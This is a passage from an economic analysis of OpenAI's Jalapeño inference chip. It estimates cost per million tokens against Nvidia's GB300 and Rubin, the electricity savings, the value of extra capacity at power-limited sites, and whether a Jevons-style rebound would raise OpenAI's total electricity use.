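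For the same reason, multiplying the 10 gigawatts in the Broadcom agreement by Jalapeño's 1.2 would not give a useful forecast. Much of that power would go to later OpenAI chips, and the Nvidia chips available by then would be better too.

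## Working out the effect on cost per token and on total electricity use

Electricity is a small part of what Jalapeño could save OpenAI. On DeepSeek R1, the chip's lower power use cuts the cost of a million tokens by about 0.05 cents, from about 4 cents on a GB300. Most of any saving will come from spending less on equipment per token and from serving more tokens at sites short of power. OpenAI's total electricity use probably won't fall, because the company can use the freed power to serve more requests.

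### What a million tokens costs on a GB300

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of the machine divided by the number of tokens it handles in an hour:

cost per million tokens = (capital + power + other operating costs per hour) ÷ millions of tokens per hour

Ibarra and colleagues put the cost of owning a GB300 at $2.36 per package per hour, including the hardware, the data center and electricity. At its peak on DeepSeek R1, one package handles 16,490 tokens per second, or 59.4 million an hour:

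$2.36 ÷ 59.4 = 4.0 cents per million mixed tokens

A second source gives a similar hourly cost. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an article on the website of the investment firm Wing, draws on recent purchase orders for GB300 racks. The buyer paid just under $5.0 million per rack, including about $3.4 million for the accelerators. Installation brings the total to $5.68 million, or $1.80 per package-hour over five years. Renting data-center space adds about $0.50, for a total of $2.31 if the rack is busy all the time. Space rents don't always include electricity, so the match with $2.36 may be partly coincidence.

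Data Gravity also puts the average US industrial electricity price in June 2026 at 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the 2.12 kilowatts that a GB300 package needs at the meter cost 19 cents an hour, or 8 percent of the $2.36. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center filled with GB200s costs $8.5 billion a year. The model's assumptions about power prices, cooling and utilization imply an annual electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7 percent of that total.

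Several other assumptions affect cost more than the whole electricity bill does. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the servers last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Data Gravity calculates that a GB300 costs $2.56 per hour of use if busy 90 percent of the time and $3.84 if busy 60 percent.

These are costs for a company that owns its hardware. OpenAI rents much of its Nvidia hardware from companies that need to make a profit, so it probably pays more than 4 cents per million tokens for work like this.

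### The electricity in a million tokens

At its peak on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño handles 19,641 tokens per second for each kilowatt of rated chip power. It therefore uses 0.014 kilowatt-hours to handle a million tokens (one kilowatt for 51 seconds), while the GB300 uses 0.024 kilowatt-hours (one kilowatt for 85 seconds). The table gives the electricity cost in cents per million mixed tokens.

| Power figure and electricity price | GB300 | Jalapeño | Saving |
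|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power, 8 cents per kWh | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Rated chip power, 9.17 cents per kWh | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| All-in power, 9.17 cents per kWh | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Including the rest of the equipment and cooling raises the electricity cost for both chips but shrinks the saving, because Jalapeño needs more supporting equipment per watt of chip than the GB300 does. The 0.05-cent saving is based on each Jalapeño drawing 1.5 kilowatts at the meter. Across the estimated range of 1.4 to 1.6 kilowatts, the saving is 0.03 to 0.07 cents. With on-site gas power at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would still be only about 0.11 cents.

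OpenAI charges far more than this for its tokens. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) gives the prices of its two cheaper current models, and OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the price of the more expensive one. The last column assumes the benchmark's mix of eight prompt tokens for every answer token.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Price per million mixed tokens |
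|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.14 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $2.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $14.44 |

A saving of 0.05 cents is about 0.3 percent of Luna's price and less than 0.02 percent of Sol's. The comparison is loose because OpenAI has not disclosed the models' sizes, and a model that does more arithmetic per token than DeepSeek R1 would use more electricity. OpenAI also discounts repeated input. But Sol would have to use many times as much electricity as DeepSeek R1 for the saving to noticeably change its price.

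### What Jalapeño itself might cost per hour

One Jalapeño handles 49.5 million tokens an hour on DeepSeek R1, 83 percent as many as a GB300. Its cost per token is therefore no higher than the GB300's if it costs $1.97 an hour or less to own and run.

SemiAnalysis sells its detailed cost estimate for Jalapeño, but two of its public findings give a rough lower limit on the chip's hourly cost. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin, and almost the same number per dollar. If both are true at the same speed per user, a megawatt of Jalapeños must cost more than a megawatt of Rubins. Rubin costs $3.57 an hour per package and needs about 3.4 kilowatts, or $1.05 an hour per kilowatt. A Jalapeño needs 1.4 to 1.6 kilowatts, so it would cost at least $1.50 to $1.70 an hour.

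| Hourly cost per package | Cost per million mixed tokens | Compared with GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 at $2.36 | 4.0 cents | – |
| Jalapeño at $1.97 | 4.0 cents | Same |
| Jalapeño at $1.70 | 3.4 cents | 14% lower |
| Jalapeño at $1.50 | 3.0 cents | 24% lower |
| Jalapeño at $1.10 | 2.2 cents | 44% lower |

The last row covers the possibility that SemiAnalysis assumes Jalapeño needs less power than SemiAnalysis's own rack figures suggest. If a Jalapeño needs half as much power as a GB300, the lower limit drops to about $1.10. Otherwise, the saving at peak throughput is probably no more than about a quarter. That saving would still be up to 1 cent per million tokens, or about 20 times the electricity saving.

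Jalapeño could save much more on fast answers. At about 170 tokens per second per user, a GB300 with multi-token prediction handles 4,744 tokens per second, so a million tokens cost 13.8 cents. Jalapeño handles about 8,580 without multi-token prediction. At $1.50 to $1.70 an hour, a million tokens on Jalapeño cost 4.9 to 5.5 cents, which is 60 to 65 percent less than on the GB300.

### Why Jalapeño and Rubin come out even

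Jalapeño ties with Rubin even though only Rubin uses speculative decoding. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño to pull ahead when OpenAI adds the technique.

The forecast three- to fivefold saving is possible only at very high speeds per user. At 169 tokens per second per user, Jalapeño already runs at 62 percent of its peak throughput. Speculative decoding raised the GB300's peak by about 11 percent. If it does the same for Jalapeño, it can cut the cost at this speed by at most a factor of about 1.8 (1.11 ÷ 0.62), because throughput can't exceed the chip's new peak.

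The tie probably doesn't hold for full batches either. Ibarra and colleagues found that the GB200's tokens cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about 3 times as much at 200 to 250. At low speeds the GB200 is slightly cheaper per token than the GB300, so Rubin's tokens should cost no more than about 2.7 cents per million mixed tokens. Jalapeño's would cost 3.0 to 3.4 cents at $1.50 to $1.70 an hour, or 2.7 to 3.1 cents with an 11 percent gain from speculative decoding. Rubin therefore looks slightly cheaper for ordinary traffic, while Jalapeño should match or beat it for fast services.

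### Broadcom's margin and the cost of the design

Part of Jalapeño's cost advantage over Nvidia's chips comes from a lower supplier markup rather than from how well the chip works. Nvidia charges far more for its accelerators than they cost to make. For Jalapeño, OpenAI pays Broadcom, whose margins Shan and colleagues describe as lower than Nvidia's, though still high.

Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. If a chip costs $10,000 to make, a supplier with a 75 percent gross margin would charge $40,000, while one with a 50 percent margin would charge $20,000 for the same chip.

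The effect on a whole data center is smaller because the buyer also pays for memory, networking, cooling and the building. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate from Bernstein, an investment research firm, that with custom chips sold at margins of around 50 percent, the same capital buys nearly 19 percent more racks, so each rack takes about 16 percent less capital. A 16 percent reduction in the GB300's 4 cents would save about 0.6 cents, still roughly 12 times the electricity saving.

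Shan and colleagues stress that a cheaper supplier isn't enough, because Meta and Microsoft could also avoid paying Nvidia's margin but have made little progress with their own chips.

OpenAI also has to pay for the design itself, a cost that Nvidia spreads over all its customers. The engineers, software and test chips cost the same whether OpenAI makes ten thousand Jalapeños or a million. OpenAI has not published the amount, so suppose it is $1 billion:

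| Jalapeños built | Design cost per chip | Per hour over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 (about 100 MW) | $13,300 | $0.30 |
| 750,000 (about 1 GW) | $1,330 | $0.03 |

At 100 megawatts, the design cost would add 30 cents an hour to each chip, raising its hourly cost from $1.70 to $2.00, just above the GB300's break-even point. At a gigawatt, the design cost would hardly matter. Later generations can reuse some of the software and experience, but each needs a new design. OpenAI says its second generation is already "deep in development" and its third is taking shape.

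Jalapeño could save OpenAI money on the Nvidia chips it continues to use. TechInsights says Jalapeño gives the company negotiating leverage with Nvidia and other suppliers. A gigawatt of GB300 racks costs about $37 billion at Data Gravity's price, so a 1 percent discount would be worth about $370 million. However, OpenAI's landlords buy most of those racks and would have to pass the discount on for OpenAI to benefit.

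### What an extra megawatt is worth

Where power is scarce, the main benefit of efficiency is extra output. If OpenAI has 100 megawatts of IT power, and Jalapeño does 1.2 times as much work per watt as the GB300 (the rack-level estimate), it could use the gain in two ways.

It could serve the same number of tokens with 83 megawatts. This would save about $11 million a year, based on Epoch AI's figures for cooling and utilization and the June electricity price.

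Or it could fill all 100 megawatts and do the work of 120 megawatts of GB300s. *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* put the cost of building a gigawatt at around $50 billion in 2025, so 20 more megawatts would cost about $1 billion to build. Under Epoch AI's model, they would cost about $170 million a year to own and run, about 16 times the electricity saving.

The $170 million is what OpenAI would have to spend to get the same extra output from Nvidia chips at another site. How much of it OpenAI gains depends on whether Jalapeños cost more or less than the GB300s they replace. By the estimates above, the two cost roughly the same per kilowatt per hour, at about $1.05 or more for Jalapeño and $1.11 for the GB300. If so, most of the $170 million is a gain.

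If OpenAI can't get another 20 megawatts at any price, it also loses the revenue that power would have brought in. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI earned about $1.63 for each dollar it spent serving customers. At that rate, $170 million of extra capacity would bring in about $280 million a year.

This is also why a cheap chip can be a bad choice at a power-limited site. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at Computex that it makes no sense to choose the wrong architecture just because its chips cost less. A chip that cost 10 percent less per hour but produced 20 percent fewer tokens per megawatt would leave an operator with less to sell.

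Extra capacity is valuable only while customers want it. In early December, a headline on The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) pointed to unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If these conditions spread, OpenAI could rent more GB300 capacity cheaply, and the extra output from Jalapeño would be worth less.

### How much OpenAI spends on inference

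The latest published figure for OpenAI's inference spending is from the first quarter of 2026. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the company's cost of revenue, mainly inference, was $3.5 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion. Gross margin was 39 percent, up from 33 percent a year earlier. OpenAI spent another $8.6 billion on research and development.

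Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. If the gross margin was still 39 percent, the cost of revenue grew to about $6.1 billion.

Suppose Jalapeño took over a tenth of that work and did it for 20 percent less. OpenAI would save 2 percent of its serving costs, or about $120 million a quarter, and its gross margin would rise by about 1.2 percentage points. The saving would be useful but small next to the $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss for the same quarter, which excludes stock-based pay.

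The savings could grow quickly with the business. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). With the same 39 percent margin, its serving costs would be $64 billion, and a 2 percent saving would be about $1.3 billion a year. That saving assumes Jalapeño does a tenth of the work, which is unlikely as an average for 2027 because most of that year's chips will arrive near the end of the year.

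### Margins, prices or speed

OpenAI can keep the savings, cut its prices, or provide faster answers for the same price. In its August post, it mentions all three: revenue growing faster than the cost to serve, more affordable AI, and a fast mode with the efficiency previously available only for large batches.

The published results support the claim about speed, at least by rated power. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño handles 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt while giving each user 169 tokens per second. The GB300 peaks at 11,781, with a full batch and slower answers. OpenAI could therefore use nearly all of the efficiency gain to speed up answers, and chip power per token would stay about the same. By the rack estimates, however, Jalapeño would handle about a quarter fewer tokens per kilowatt than the GB300 in this comparison, so the faster service would use more electricity per token.

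OpenAI has changed its prices several times since the summer, in both directions:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna falls by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra launches at $10 for input and $50 for output; GPT-5.6 Sol had cost $5 and $30 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol launches at $2 and $10, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna launches at $0.10 and $0.50, down from $0.20 and $1.20 |

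iClarified's *OpenAI Cuts GPT-5.6 Luna Pricing by 80%, Terra by 20%* (2026) reports the July cuts, and Caixin's *OpenAI推出新模型GPT‑6 Astra API提价* (2026) reports Astra's launch price. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) gives the old and new prices for the September cuts, which OpenAI attributed to better caching and inference.

Savings from Jalapeño can't have funded any of these price cuts, because OpenAI had only sample chips at the time. The cuts are also far larger than the chip's savings alone could fund. In the example above, passing on the whole saving would lower the average price by about 1 percent.

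Competition seems to affect prices more than chip costs do. 金融界 reports that OpenAI lowered its prices to win more business customers, and gained some who wanted a cheaper alternative to Anthropic's Claude. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, argues that the simple per-token prices OpenAI and its rivals charge developers suggest these companies are putting growth ahead of short-term profit.

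OpenAI also has strong reasons to keep the savings. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion in 2027, and Dina reports that its lack of a credit rating makes borrowing expensive. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, says OpenAI will pass efficiency gains on to users, but she also says growth will fund research and infrastructure. The first Jalapeños will probably improve margins or pay for faster services before they noticeably lower standard prices.

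### When cheaper tokens mean more electricity

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because coal power had become cheap enough for new purposes. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound. If the rebound is larger than the original saving, they call it the Jevons paradox.

Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, expects this to happen with AI. She writes that as AI becomes cheaper, a company could review every contract or prepare a tailored analysis for every customer. She presents this as a benefit, since OpenAI would sell more, but doesn't discuss the effect on electricity use.

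*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists better efficiency and elastic demand as the two conditions for a direct rebound. Elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 1, a 10 percent price cut raises use by about 11 percent, so total spending stays the same.

In the textbook case, price and energy per token fall by the same percentage, and total energy use rises if the elasticity is above 1. Jalapeño doesn't fit that case neatly, because electricity is such a small part of the cost. By all-in power, it uses about 15 percent less energy per token than the GB300. The price could fall by more or less than that:

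| Fall in price per token | Elasticity above which total electricity use rises |
|---|---|
| 1.2% (OpenAI passes on only the electricity saving) | 13 |
| 15% (price falls as much as energy per token) | 1 |
| 24% (OpenAI passes on a large saving in total cost) | 0.6 |

Each threshold is the logarithm of the energy ratio divided by the logarithm of the price ratio. The rows assume that OpenAI sells tokens at cost. It charges more than that, so the same saving in cents would be a smaller percentage cut in price, and the threshold elasticity would be higher. Savings on hardware are more likely than savings on electricity to cause a Jevons effect, because they allow larger price cuts.

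### How strongly demand responds

Researchers have not settled how elastic demand for tokens is. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found an elasticity just above 1, using daily price changes on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose between companies running the same model.

Some of that response comes from developers switching to a cheaper provider, which doesn't increase the total number of tokens used. Demirer and colleagues therefore consider a short-run Jevons effect unlikely. But their estimate can't account for changes over a year or two, as companies build new products around cheaper tokens.

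*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also found that demand is inelastic overall. But when some efficient models became very cheap, people used them for many more tasks and with longer contexts, and total consumption rose. That increase is closer to the long-run effect Friar describes, although those models also became faster and better, so price may not explain all of the growth.

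For coding agents, it is hard to separate the effect of lower prices on token use from the effect of more capable models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the average coding-agent request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while quality-adjusted prices fell. But its estimates of how much users responded to price were slightly negative with some methods and positive with another. More capable models attract harder work, which takes more tokens whatever the price. Much of the added text is probably repeated input that the system has already stored, so energy use will have grown more slowly than the token count.

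*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that large price cuts alongside growing use are "consistent with" a Jevons-like rebound, though demand might also have grown without the price cuts.

### Why a full site uses the same power anyway

Elasticity matters less while OpenAI is short of power. If requests are waiting for capacity, OpenAI will fill a 100-megawatt site whichever chips it installs. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the site would use about 710,000 megawatt-hours a year with either chip but serve about 20 percent more tokens with Jalapeños.

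At a full site, this can happen without a fall in prices, because the extra demand already exists and efficiency lets OpenAI serve more of it. In the usual account of the Jevons paradox, efficiency lowers the price and the lower price attracts more use.

A Jalapeño site could use less electricity than a GB300 site if its chips stayed well below the power OpenAI had reserved for them, as they did in the tests. But a company short of power would add more chips to use the spare power.

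Total electricity use would fall only if OpenAI built fewer or smaller sites. If it had a fixed number of tokens to serve, it could build 100 megawatts of capacity for Jalapeños instead of 120 megawatts for GB300s. The 20 megawatts avoided would have used about 140,000 megawatt-hours a year.

OpenAI's spending plans, however, are growing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that in February OpenAI gave investors a target of around $600 billion for computing through 2030, and that a private presentation in July put spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion. The two figures may not cover the same things, but OpenAI already had working Jalapeño samples by July and shows no sign of having cut its plans because of them.

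Past data center figures suggest that efficiency slows the growth of electricity use without stopping it. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that, over an earlier period, workloads across all data centers grew by 340 percent while energy use grew by only 20 to 70 percent. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by more than 60 percent, but total use still rose.

AI companies have seen a similar pattern. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that training used more energy even as hardware and algorithms improved, as developers used the improvements to pursue better models. Neither result shows how much energy the companies would have used without the improvements, so both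 are stronger evidence that total use rose than that efficiency caused the rise.

The usual efficiency measures can't show whether Jalapeño reduces total electricity use. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) points out that power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total power to its computing power, does not capture changes in demand. Tokens per watt has the same limitation. OpenAI would have to publish how much electricity its data centers consume in total and how many tokens they serve.
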